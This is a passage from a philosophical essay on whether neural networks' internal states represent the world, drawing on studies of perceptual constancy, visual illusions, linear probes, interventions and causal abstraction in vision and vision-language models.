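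Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, argue that trained networks do not need internal representations either. They use "representation" to mean a symbol that stands for something in the world. A programmer can decide what each symbol in an ordinary computer stands for, but nobody decides this for the activity inside a network. They also argue that nobody has managed to break a network's activity down into operations on symbols. Engineers often take an image's embedding, which is the activity it produces in a late layer, and use it for another task. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this makes the embedding a representation for the engineer, not for the network. They add that nobody can recover the original image exactly from the embedding alone.

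Beckmann and colleagues prefer to compare training to forming a habit, and draw on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A blind man who is used to his cane feels the kerb at the cane's tip, without working out the kerb's shape from the pressure on his palm. They think training similarly changes all the weights together, without storing separate symbols. One of their examples is RotNet, a network trained to tell whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. It relies heavily on faces and objects, as Merleau-Ponty thought people do when a mirror makes a whole room look tilted. A network trained only on upright faces fails when the faces are upside down. Beckmann and colleagues take this as evidence that it has no symbols, since a system with symbols could turn them the right way up.

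These arguments count against symbols, but much less against representations in general. On Neander's and Shea's theories, a system can have representations even if no programmer assigned meanings to its states and no one could recover the whole image from any of them. The upside-down faces are weak evidence too. Merleau-Ponty observed that people also find such faces strange and hard to make sense of, and few would conclude from this that people cannot represent faces.

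Beckmann and colleagues also set aside the question of whether there is a world outside experience, so they do not try to explain how a network could be wrong about the distance to a real wall. They allow that an engineer who thinks of learning as happening in the physical world may reasonably speak of representations.

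## Do trained vision systems respond to the world or to the image?

On theories such as Burge's and Schulte's, a visual state is about something in the world only if it tracks properties of that thing while the image changes. Experiments can't show that such a theory is true, but they can show whether a trained network's response tracks the object or its image. If it tracks the image, these theories give no reason to say that the network's states are about the object. A network that tracks the object has met one condition for content, as the white-balancing camera does in most rooms, but may still fail the others.

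### Scoring constancy

A good test changes an object's image without changing the object, and also changes the object without changing its image.

Here is an invented example. A box 40 cm tall stands 8 m from a camera. A second box stands 2 m away, and the experimenter adjusts its height until a network's output is the same for both boxes. If the network responds to real size, this happens when the near box is 40 cm tall. If it responds only to size in the image, it happens at 10 cm, because a box four times closer produces an image four times taller. Suppose it happens at 20 cm. The Thouless ratio, a standard measure of constancy, turns this into a score:

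(log 20 − log 10) ÷ (log 40 − log 10) = 0.5

A full match to the world scores 1 and a full match to the image scores 0. A score above 1 means that the system overcorrects, and a score below 0 means that it makes an error that matching the image does not explain. The logarithms make the step from 10 to 20 cm count as much as the step from 20 to 40 cm. Colour studies often leave out the logarithms, which would make the score here 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. Scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

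A network that output 40 cm for every box would also give a stable output as the far box moved. The experimenter therefore needs boxes of different sizes whose images are the same size, such as a 10 cm box at 2 m, a 20 cm box at 4 m and a 40 cm box at 8 m. A network that responds to real size will give a different output for each.

Only the image of the box stays the same in this part of the test. The rest of the picture has to change, for instance in how much floor is visible in front of the box, because a frozen network normally gives the same output for identical pictures. Failing to distinguish identical photographs, as with the blank wall, is therefore not evidence about a network's constancy.

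### Models that answer questions about pictures

The largest test so far used vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 155 of these models 236 tasks on colour, size and shape, mostly with photographs or videos. Average accuracy was 72.3% for shape, 58.8% for colour and 58.4% for size. The weakest models scored below 20% and the strongest, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, above 90%. On average, a model with ten times as many weights scored about 12 percentage points higher.

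Much stronger models have since replaced these, but the test would be limited even with newer models. It counts right answers, so it doesn't show whether a wrong answer was close to a match with the image. A model can also get some answers right without any constancy. For example, it may call a slanted plate round because it learned from text that plates are round. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the models compensate for physical changes or only benefit from the range of their training data.

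*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, November 2026) reported a test that is harder to pass by reading. It used computer-generated pictures of single objects on a wooden surface, with 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting. The materials differed in properties such as how rough or metallic they were. In the simplest task, a person or model saw a reference object and had to choose which of two others was made of the same material. Either the lighting or the shape differed from the reference, and guessing would be right half the time.

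| | Lighting changed | Shape changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.3% | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.9% | 74.1% | 77.0% |

Qwen3.8-27B did best of the 12 open-weight models. The older LLaVA-1.6 did no better than guessing. So at least one 2026 model recognises a material under new lighting about as well as people do, though it does worse than people when the shape changes.

Another task shows why a test has to vary the property being judged as well as the image. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues showed pairs of objects and asked whether the materials were the same, which object looked glossier and which looked more metallic. When two objects had the same gloss and metal settings and differed only in shape, people reported a difference in gloss 36.6% of the time and Qwen only 22%. Some of Qwen's apparent advantage in constancy comes from a general tendency to answer "same".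 When the settings differed and Qwen had reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look, it still answered "same material" in 39.5% of cases, compared with 14% for people.

That tendency doesn't explain all of Qwen's results. Qwen correctly judged whether the materials were the same in 68.3% of all pairs, compared with 63.3% for people. A model that always answered "same" also couldn't have chosen between two candidates in the simpler task.

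### Networks trained to see through the lighting

Smaller networks are easier to study because researchers can control everything they learn from. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) rendered pictures of objects floating in a simple room and trained networks to identify each object's surface colour from 1,600 standard paint samples. One group of networks learned from scenes under 279 natural lights. The researchers tested this group under four new lights, two of which were outside the range used in training. In three quarters of cases, the colour constancy score was above 0.83, which is high even for people. The average score was 0.96 under a yellowish light, a common variation in daylight, and 0.82 under a reddish one.

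Another group of systems had the same design but was trained on scenes under a single light. It identified 86% of the colours correctly under that light. Under the four new lights, it was rarely close, and most of its scores were below 0.

This result fits Balthazar's point that a history under one unchanging light doesn't favour responding to surfaces over responding to stimuli. The tests under new lights show that the network had not learned to recognise surface colours in a way that survives a change of lighting, though the 86% alone might have suggested that it had.

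Flachot and colleagues also trained a simple classifier (a kind of probe) on each of the five layers of the networks that had learned from many lights, to identify the surface colour from that layer's activity. Constancy increased steadily from the first layer to the last, so activity in the later layers follows the surface more closely than activity in the early ones. This result is about whole layers and doesn't show that any single unit follows reflectance.

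A network can score well using quite different cues from the ones people use. *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy* (Flachot, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and a network judge the lightness of a grey surface. Each picture showed two patches, one in the shadow of a large sphere and one lit by a lamp. People adjusted the lit patch until the two seemed to be the same shade of grey, and the researchers worked out the equivalent setting for the network from its output.

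The network's average score was 0.79 and people's was 0.32. Suppose the shaded patch reflects 40% of the light and the other patch receives three times as much light. A perfect match would also reflect 40%, and a patch that sent the same amount of light to the eye would reflect 13%. At the average scores, a person would choose a patch that reflects about 19%, and the network would choose one that reflects about 32%. People usually do better in real rooms, and the researchers suggest that the plain, matte scenes on a flat screen may have made the task harder for people.

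The researchers then removed cues one at a time. When they adjusted the surface around the lit patch so that both patches had equally bright surroundings, people's score fell to 0.09, but the network's hardly changed. Removing the shadows from the floor sharply lowered the network's score but barely affected people's. The network relied on shadows and shading, while people relied on the contrast between a patch and its immediate surroundings.

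Heidari-Gorji and colleagues gave their task with the grey lizards to a network that estimates the surface colour at every pixel, and found a closer resemblance to people. Recolouring the surroundings lowered the network's constancy by 87 percentage points in the office scene and 78 in the landscape, somewhat more than it lowered people's. The grey-world rule was much worse than the network at reproducing people's pattern of errors. In the office, the rule's constancy fell by 85 points when the surroundings changed colour and by 88 when the researchers added coloured objects instead, a change that affected people much less. The added objects lowered the network's constancy by 37 points, which was more than they lowered people's but less than they lowered the rule's.

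Networks may also use cues that exist only in the training pictures. Many graphics programs produce pictures by ray tracing, which simulates individual rays of light and leaves more visual noise in the shadows. When Flachot and colleagues retrained their lightness network on such pictures, its score rose to 0.97. When they removed every other cue to the lighting, it still scored 0.07, slightly but reliably above 0. People, who had scored 0.32 on the original pictures, scored 0.29 on the noisy ones and 0.00 when only the noise was left. The network had apparently learned to use noise as a sign of shade. Its high score on these pictures may not carry over to photographs, which don't have this kind of noise.

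These networks raise a further difficulty because there were no real surfaces. The "reflectance" of a rendered wall is a number in a file. On Neander's theory, a state can represent only something that helps to cause it, so the network's states might represent the numbers and not the reflectance of any wall. A network that learned from photographs of real surfaces would avoid this problem, but controlling the lighting and measuring every surface is much harder in a real room.

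### Which illusions are evidence of constancy?

If a system compensates for changes in lighting, someone can fool it by making the lighting seem different from what it is. In the best-known example, a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. *MindSet* (2024) summarises the standard explanation, which is that the visual system judges how light a surface is from the ratio of its luminance to its neighbour's. This usually helps when the light changes, but a dark background raises the ratio, so the same mechanism that produces constancy makes the patch look lighter than it is.

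Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, showed that a network can learn to make this error without seeing an illusion in training. They trained 50 small networks to estimate the reflectance of the surface at the centre of an artificial scene with uneven lighting. The networks received only the product of light and reflectance at each point. The researchers then showed the trained networks a patch with a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, against plain backgrounds. On average, the networks overestimated its reflectance by 0.36 against the darkest background and underestimated it by 0.17 against the lightest.

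Dark backgrounds also have the stronger effect in people, and Corney and Lotto offer an explanation. If light and reflectance both lie between 0 and 1, a brightness of 0.7 means that the reflectance is at least 0.7, while a brightness of 0.2 allows any reflectance from 0.2 to 1. Dark regions are therefore more ambiguous, and a system that relies on past experience to resolve the ambiguity will tend to make larger errors there. In their view, an illusion occurs when the true source of a stimulus is not its most likely source.

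The colour networks trained under many lights made a similar error. Flachot and colleagues cut out an object rendered under one light and pasted it into a room rendered under another. The networks usually named the wrong colour, and their errors tended to be larger when the two lights differed more. We would expect this from a system that uses the room to work out the light on the object. The room would not have affected a network that responded only to the light coming from the object.

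An illusion alone does not prove constancy. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks trained only to remove noise or blur from pictures. In about 80% of cases, the simpler networks shifted the brightness of a patch in the same direction as people do, although nobody had trained them to estimate surfaces. A much deeper network showed only very small illusions, mostly not in the human direction. Comparing neighbouring points is useful for many tasks, so this kind of error is good evidence of constancy only if the same network also scores well when the lighting really changes.

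Vision-language models can give the same answer as people for a different reason. Many famous illusions appear online with captions explaining them, so a model may have learned the answer from the captions. Researchers can test this with a picture that looks like a famous illusion but contains none, such as two arcs of which one really is longer. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such tests. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL-7B mistook about half of these pictures for real illusions, and earlier models mistook nearly all of them. Models made many more mistakes when the question began with words like "In this illusion". Changing the wording doesn't change the arcs or their image, so these errors are not evidence that the models have a mechanism for constancy.

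Training a network on people's answers does not help either. Yang and colleagues describe a network that learned from people's judgments of brightness illusions and sometimes showed stronger illusions than those people did. It had learned what people say about such pictures, which it could have done without being able to recognise a surface under new lighting.

Qwen's judgments of gloss are harder to explain by copying. Both Qwen and the people Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues tested tended to judge the same material glossier in the lighting of a machine shop or a Chinese garden than in that of a small cathedral. The pictures were new, and there is little reason to think captions on the internet describe this effect. But we don't know whether the shared error comes from a mechanism for constancy or from a simpler habit of treating sharp highlights as a sign of gloss.

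### Textures, poses and altered pixels

Image classifiers, the networks that name what is in a photograph, have well-known weaknesses that seem to show they respond only to the image. Most classifiers trained in the classic way rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on overall shape. Such a network might classify a cup covered in fur as an animal.

Responding to fur instead of shape is a serious weakness in a network that is supposed to recognise cups, but fur is as much a part of the world as shape is. A network that recognises fur in sun and shade, near and far, responds to a distal property, even if its designers wanted it to respond to a different one. To find out whether it responds to the fur or only to a pattern of pixels, we would have to vary the lighting and distance, as in any other test of constancy.

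Failures with unusual poses are more direct evidence, because the object stays the same while its image changes. One example is the failure on upside-down faces that Beckmann and colleagues discussed. In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) suggest that failures of this kind occur because the usual networks of the time passed each picture through a fixed series of steps and had nothing that corresponded to an object with parts that can move and turn. People also have trouble with upside-down faces, so this failure shows that a system's shape constancy covers a limited range of changes, not that it has none.

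Adversarial images don't fit anywhere on the scale from 0 to 1. To make one, someone searches for changes to the pixels that are too small for people to notice but that change a network's answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two bears that a captioning model described as "two sheep in a field" after such a change. A system that responded to the bears would have given the same answer as before, and one that responded to the image's overall pattern would have given nearly the same answer. The model must therefore depend partly on fine details that usually go along with bears or sheep in ordinary photographs but can be changed separately.

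The fact that a system is so easily misled doesn't seem to show that it never responded to bears, though a defender of Burge might say it does. A mercury thermometer stops working below about −39 °C, when the mercury freezes, but it still responds to temperature in a warm room. Living things have similar limits. A bar magnet misleads Dretske's ocean bacteria, and people's colour constancy can be poor for flat patches on a monitor. If failure in some artificial condition meant that a system never responded to anything distal, then hardly any animal would respond to anything distal.

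Teleosemantic theories strengthen this reply, because they hold that what a state represents depends on the conditions in which selection or learning shaped it. A failure outside those conditions can then be a plain error about the world. If one of the captioning model's states has the function of indicating bears, the altered photograph makes that state misrepresent them.

The reply works only if the thing and its image did not always vary together within the training range. This condition held for the colour networks that learned from many lights, because each surface sent different light to the sensor under different lamps. When networks that learned from one light fail under new lights, the failure does count against the idea that they responded to surface colour all along, because nothing in their training had required them to separate surface colour from the image. So to decide how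 much a failure matters, we need to know what varied during training as well as what the network got wrong.

### Do different systems come to represent the same things?

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis would make constancy in machines unsurprising. If all good networks converge on the same representation of reality, they should eventually track the real sizes and colours of things, which are part of that reality.

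*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that systems develop similar representations only to the extent that they have similar senses, tasks, resources and experience. In biology, an animal's umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. A bee's includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers, which people can't see, but not red. Networks resemble human brains partly because engineers train them on photographs people took, using categories people named. A network that sorts dogs by breed and one that finds tumours will pick out different features, and neither is a better model of the world than the other.

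The studies of constancy fit this view better than the Platonic one. People and the lightness network both responded to some extent to the real shade of a surface, but by different means. Flachot and colleagues compared how similar colours were in a network's internal activity with how similar they look to people. In their simplest type of network, a map of human colour similarity accounted for up to 88% of the pattern. In the other types, which identified surface colours more accurately, it never accounted for more than 53%. The more accurate networks therefore resembled people less, which is surprising if every improvement brings a network closer to one shared representation.

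A defender of the Platonic view could answer that these networks were small and had only one task, and that larger ones with more varied training would be more alike. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since echolocation, touch and sight can all indicate a solid obstacle. But they expect differences to remain, because more brain capacity and more data wouldn't give a bee a human's representations.

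How closely a network resembles people is an imperfect guide to whether it responds to the world or to the image. A network can track a distal property by means that no person uses, as the lightness network did with shadows. It can also give the same answers as people without tracking any distal property, as the models did when they repeated facts about illusions.

If a golden ball rolls behind a blue box, people continue to represent it and expect it to come out on the other side. Peters and Kriegeskorte use this example to explain what they think the usual kind of network lacked. A network that processes each frame of a film separately can't represent the hidden ball, since nothing in the current frame depends on it. A network that carries information over from earlier frames could in principle represent it, although Peters and Kriegeskorte described getting such networks to do this with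 natural video as a challenge. A hidden ball would be a very clear test of whether a network responds to the world or to the image, because the ball is no longer in the image.

If Bosch and colleagues are right, we should expect constancy mainly where a task requires it. Training a robot to grasp cans favours states that vary with the cans' distance. A network that only labels objects in photographs can identify a can at any distance, and may never need to separate the can's size from its distance.

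## Can a network's internal states be read as representations?

A network that only names the objects in a photograph never reports a distance, so its answers don't show whether it has separated an object's size from its distance. Even a system that reports distances correctly could do so in several ways. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this point with a driver, Maha, who has to fetch her children from a school that she has never driven to from where she is. Her arrival alone doesn't show whether she used a map, tried every route in turn, or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead there.

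Researchers can record every number that a network calculates on the way from image to answer, change any of those numbers and run the network again. The numbers in one layer are the network's activity at that stage. It is difficult to say when this activity represents something, such as depth or a dog, and is not just a step in a calculation.

### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed that an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies these three criteria to neural networks.

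Yetman's own list has four conditions. The first is that the state, R, carries information about some feature, z, which Yetman writes as I(R, z) > 0. The amount of information is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains given R. Suppose a wall is near in half of all photographs and far in the other half, so that H(z) is 1 bit. If a unit in the network is active for 90% of the near walls and 10% of the far ones, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the unit carries 0.53 bits about the wall's distance.

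This condition is much too weak on its own, because any amount of information above zero satisfies it. A unit that was active for 51% of near walls and 49% of far ones would meet it with about 0.0003 bits. The measure is also symmetric, so the wall carries as much information about the unit as the unit does about the wall, yet nobody thinks that the wall represents the unit. Finally, a single state carries information about many things at once. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, as well as about the streets, but it doesn't represent the ink.

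Yetman's other conditions are meant to exclude such cases. The system must be able to exploit the information, as a driver does when navigating by the map but not when using it to mop up milk. Exploiting the information must enable behaviour related to z that is robust to small changes in circumstances. R must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Yetman thinks the four conditions together are sufficient for representation, but leaves open whether they are necessary.

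The white-balancing camera seems to meet all four conditions. Its gains carry information about the lamp's colour, the camera uses them to correct the picture, and the correction works in most rooms. If someone changed the gains by hand, the picture's colours would shift accordingly. But the gains also meet the conditions if z is the ratio of the average readings on the chip, since Yetman allows z to be a feature of the input as well as of the surroundings. The conditions therefore don't settle whether the camera was wrong about the red wall.

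Yetman deliberately omits Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, which requires that accurate states explain success and inaccurate ones explain failure. Yetman objects that a driver who holds a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will serve a driver who stays on the highways. This is a good objection to linking accuracy too closely with success, but it doesn't show that a state could have content without the possibility of being wrong. The second map is a clear case of a representation that is mostly wrong. We need this criterion if we want to know whether a machine's states are accurate or inaccurate.

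Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, explain some of the disagreement by distinguishing three levels at which researchers use the word "representation". At Level 1, any state that carries information counts. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the state must influence what the system does. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research.

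The levels differ in what we can call an error. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose that a brain area responds identically to faces and to such outlets. At Level 1, it represents "a face or a face-like thing" and its response is never an error, which is the disjunction problem again. At Level 2, a researcher can assume that the area's task is to find other people, which makes its response to the outlet a mistake. At Level 3, researchers look for the state that caused a particular failure, such as the state that made a robot's hand close on empty air as if something were there.

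Baker and colleagues accept that nothing at Level 2 determines which task is the right one to assume. Level 3 is an improvement, because an experiment can show which state made the hand close. But closing on air is a failure only if the hand was supposed to close on something, and the experiment doesn't establish that. Laboratory experiments can test for information and use, but error also requires a standard of success, which proponents of teleosemantic theories look for in a system's history.

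### How a probe and an intervention work

A linear probe can estimate distance from a layer of a network by multiplying each number in the layer by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the layer has only two numbers for each part of an image, and for one part of a photograph they are 2 and 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the probe gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which we can take as a distance of 2 m. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on photographs with measured distances, without changing the network, and then test the probe on new photographs.

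If a probe predicts depth well from a layer's activity, the layer has some information about depth. If it fails, we learn less, since another probe might succeed. The probe has to be simple, because a complicated enough one could compute the depth itself. A depth network is in effect a very complicated probe of the raw pixels, and its success doesn't show that the pixels represent depth. Yetman compares the simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt, since if a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too.

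As a control, researchers then repeat the procedure on a network of the same design with random weights. In photographs of rooms, the floor near the bottom of the picture is usually closer than the wall above it, so a probe can estimate distance fairly well from position alone. If the probe does much better on the trained network, its success cannot be due only to such regularities or to the network's design.

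A probe may still have found something that merely correlates with the property it was trained to detect. Yetman describes work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones from a language model's activity. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes a similar precaution for vision. Its probes estimate the direction from which a camera views a scene, and the tests include directions outside the training range. Simple measurements of the image cannot pass those tests.

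None of this shows that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activity and let the rest of the network run. In our example, adding 0.6 to the first number and 0.8 to the second gives 2.6 and 1.8, and the probe's reading rises to 3 m. If the network's output then places the object a metre farther away, the state affects the output. If the output stays the same, the state may still have a role, because the network may have the same information elsewhere. Yetman compares this to a house hit by lightning during a grease fire, which would have burned down without the lightning. Researchers also need to check that other properties stay the same. If the output also changes from a dog to a horse, they have altered more than depth.

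### Depth in a network that only names things

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) applied most of these steps to a network trained only to name what is in photographs. The network divides each image into 196 square patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch at each of its 12 layers. Sanghavi trained probes on 675 photographs of indoor scenes with measured depth and tested them on another 654.

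The best probes estimated depth with an average error of 0.875 m, compared with 1.12 m at the same layer of a network with random weights. The trained network had therefore learned something about depth, although nobody had trained it to. A probe with over 250 times as many parameters did slightly worse than the simple one, which suggests that the depth information was easy to read and that the larger probe had overfitted the training photographs.

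Sanghavi then removed the direction that the probe reads. In the two-number example, this means subtracting twice the probe's weights from 2 and 1, which leaves 0.8 and −0.6 and a reading of zero. At layer 8, removing the probe's direction raised its average error from 0.875 m to 1.60 m, while removing a random direction made almost no difference.

This result is weaker than it looks. The probe reads only one direction, so removing that direction was bound to damage the probe. With 768 numbers, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the probe's, so removing it would have little effect. Sanghavi concedes that the experiment shows only that the direction matters to the probe. To show that the network uses depth to name things, someone would have to change the direction and see whether the names changed.

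To follow the depth signal through the network, Sanghavi also took 20 pairs of images with very different depths and, at layer 8, replaced one image's value along the depth direction with the other's, leaving everything else unchanged. One layer later, 76% of the effect remained, and at the last layer, 18%. Sanghavi concludes that later layers partly recompute depth from the rest of the activity. The probes also did worse at the last layer than in the middle layers, perhaps because much of the depth information is irrelevant to naming. The network therefore carries information about distance in a usable form, but may make little use of it.

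*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) has a similar limitation. It studies a vision-language model whose activity contains information about where objects are. The researchers note that the model might not use the information a probe finds, so they pushed the activity along the probe's direction and checked whether the object's apparent position shifted. But they measured the shift with the probe, so this test alone doesn't show that the model would have answered a question about the object differently. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct test, replacing the direction for one concept with the direction for another and checking whether the model then behaves as if the second object were in the picture.

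### Depth in an image generator

An older experiment, which Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) reported in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, best fits the full procedure. They studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. It starts with random noise and removes it gradually, over 15 steps in this experiment, until a picture emerges. The version they used had learned from pictures and captions, with no information about depth.

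Researchers testing whether Stable Diffusion represents depth used it to generate 1,000 pictures. They kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones, such as those with distorted objects or those without depth, like comic art. Since there was no real scene to measure, they used a separate depth network, MiDaS, to estimate the relative depth of every part of each finished picture. They trained linear probes on 246 pictures to predict these estimates from Stable Diffusion's internal activity and tested them on the other 371. At the last step of image generation, the probes' typical error was 0.47 on a relative scale. On a randomised copy of the model, the lowest error was 0.95.

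The depth information appeared surprisingly early. After five steps the error had already fallen to 0.53, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. In one example, a probe could recover the layout of a hotel room at this stage, but MiDaS could not extract any depth information from the unfinished picture until step 11. The probe is therefore unlikely to have been measuring only depth cues already visible in the picture.

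For the intervention, Chen and colleagues shifted each test picture's depth map 90 to 120 pixels sideways and up or down. They then ran the program again with the same description and starting noise. During the first three steps they adjusted the internal activity until the probe's reading matched the shifted map, and then they let the program finish. If the activity had no effect on depth, the new picture should have had the same layout as the old one. Over 1,855 attempts, the median difference between the new picture's depth and the intended map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures, so the layout had moved part of the way towards the intended map.

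This is good evidence of use as well as information, but it is less clear what the state could be wrong about. A robot's estimate of a can's depth is wrong if the can is somewhere else. Stable Diffusion's pictures, however, usually show scenes that don't exist, and its internal state comes before the picture and helps produce it. The state seems more like a plan than a description. If the finished picture had a different layout, we would say the program didn't carry out the plan, not that the plan was inaccurate.

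The same question arises for robots, where there is a real scene. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one case, a robot was instructed to reach for an apple while a banana lay on the right. The researchers replaced an early internal state with the corresponding state for the word "banana" from another run, in which the banana was on the left. This could redirect the arm to the banana on the right. The copied state therefore seems to have determined *which* object to reach for, because a state that contained the banana's old position should have sent the arm to the left.

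Later in the network, other states determine where the arm goes. The researchers say these may be explicit coordinates or plans for a particular movement. If the banana is somewhere else, a coordinate is inaccurate, while a plan is only unsuccessful. Swapping states between runs redirects the arm in either case.

### Matching a network to a simpler model

Causal abstraction is a more general way to test ideas about what happens inside a network. Researchers write down a simple causal model of how the network might do a task, match the model's variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

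This could settle the question about the can. Suppose we think a network uses the earlier camera formula to calculate an object's real height from its distance and image height, and we think we have found the network's state for distance. By the formula, a 1 m object at 10 m and a 2 m object at 20 m have equally tall images. We show the network the 1 m object, but replace its state for distance with the one it has when an object is 20 m away. If the network now outputs a height of 2 m, and similar swaps always have the effect that the formula predicts, the formula is a causal abstraction of the network.

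Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a test that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The test presents two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and the task is to judge whether both pairs match or neither does. The simple model has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces match, and an output that compares the two. In a small hand-built network, two units together correspond to the first variable. If the shapes have the codes x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, one unit computes x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> and the other x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>, with any negative result replaced by 0. The two units have equal values exactly when the shapes match.

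Variables are harder to locate in networks that learn the task themselves. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not match the variables of this model to groups of units. They succeeded only after rotating the space of activity, so that a variable corresponded to a direction across many units, like the probe's direction in our example.

If an internal state plays the part of the second variable in the simple model, this suggests that it represents that the two faces have the same expression, because the faces' expressions determine the state and the output depends on it in the right way. However, Geiger and colleagues assume for this purpose that the inputs and outputs already have content, which is most of what is in dispute for a vision system. If the input represents two patterns of light on a chip rather than two faces, the state represents only that the patterns match.

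Geiger and colleagues' account of misrepresentation also depends on which model of the network we prefer. Imagine a network that fits a simple model except for one pair of different faces, which puts it into the state for "same" and leads to a wrong answer. The state misrepresents these faces according to the simple model, but it is correct according to a more complicated model that makes an exception for that pair and fits the network perfectly. To count the case as an error, we have to prefer the simpler model even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to do so. The larger system may treat the answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, or the simpler model may be a better guide to what the network will do next. The first reason is close to Adams and Maher's requirement, which a frozen network doesn't meet. The second is about what helps us predict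 the network, so it seems closer to Egan's interpretive gloss than to content that a state has in its own right.

Relying on a match has another problem. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under modest conditions such as a large enough network, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it if researchers may match variables to activity in any way they like. These matches can be extremely contrived, and they were very hard to find in experiments. Most researchers consider only linear matches, such as rotations. This is reasonable because later layers can easily use information in that form, although some small networks store information in other ways.

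Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived match gives control over the network, but they deny that it explains much. They think a good match should also predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child solved the task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also manage with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails, the internal state never represented sameness in general. This requirement is a constraint because researchers' hopes do not determine whether a network succeeds on new inputs. Trying new inputs tests whether the structure is there, but does not settle what the structure is about.

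### A dog, its texture or a label

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" to mean both something inside a network, such as a direction in its activity, and what that thing represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Probes and interventions mainly identify vehicles.

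Suppose researchers find a direction that is strong in photographs of dogs, and that the network stops answering "dog" when they remove it. The direction might represent dogs, a dog-like texture, or images that people label "dog". These nearly always occurred together in training, and removing the direction has the same effect whichever of them it represents. Unusual pictures can separate them:

| Picture | Is there a dog? | Is there a dog-like texture? | Would people label it "dog"? |
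|---|---|---|---|
| A shaved dog | Yes | No | Yes |
| A cushion covered in dog fur | No | Yes | No |
| A wolf that most people take for a dog | No | Yes | Yes |

If the direction is strong for the cushion and weak for the shaved dog, it responds to texture. But it may still represent dogs and be wrong in both cases. We can find out by experiment what the state responds to, but a state that can misrepresent doesn't always respond to what it represents, so we also need a theory of content. Neander's would favour the texture as the content, because that is what affects the network. A theory based on what counted as success in training would favour the label, since the network's weights changed whenever its answer differed from the label, whether or not there was a dog.

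Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, argues that convolutional networks, a common kind of neural network, can't represent dogs. These networks detect small patterns in an image, pool the results so that minor differences disappear, and then detect patterns among those patterns. In Lopes's view, such a network learns only similarities. A red triangle is similar to a red square in one respect and to a green triangle in another. To specify these respects, we have to mention red and triangularity. But the network has only further similarities to images it received earlier, which raise the same question without end. Lopes concludes that its states have contents such as "red-like" or "cat-like", and never represent a kind or an individual object. The argument comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who used it against the theory that people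 form general ideas by noticing similarities and ignoring differences.

The network's weights already determine the respect in which two images are similar. The regress would be serious only if the network had to specify this itself. A unit that responds strongly to red and ignores shape groups the red triangle with the red square, without needing an idea of red. Causal theories can then explain why the unit represents red by what it responds to, and theories based on training can explain it by what the unit was trained for. Lopes has a better case about concepts, such as those needed to think that this is the same dog as yesterday, and suggests adding a system of symbols to handle identity and quantity. Burge credits bees with perception although they have no concepts, so a network could lack these concepts and still have states that are right or wrong about colour. Even a state with the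 content "cat-like" would be wrong if the network applied it to a brick.

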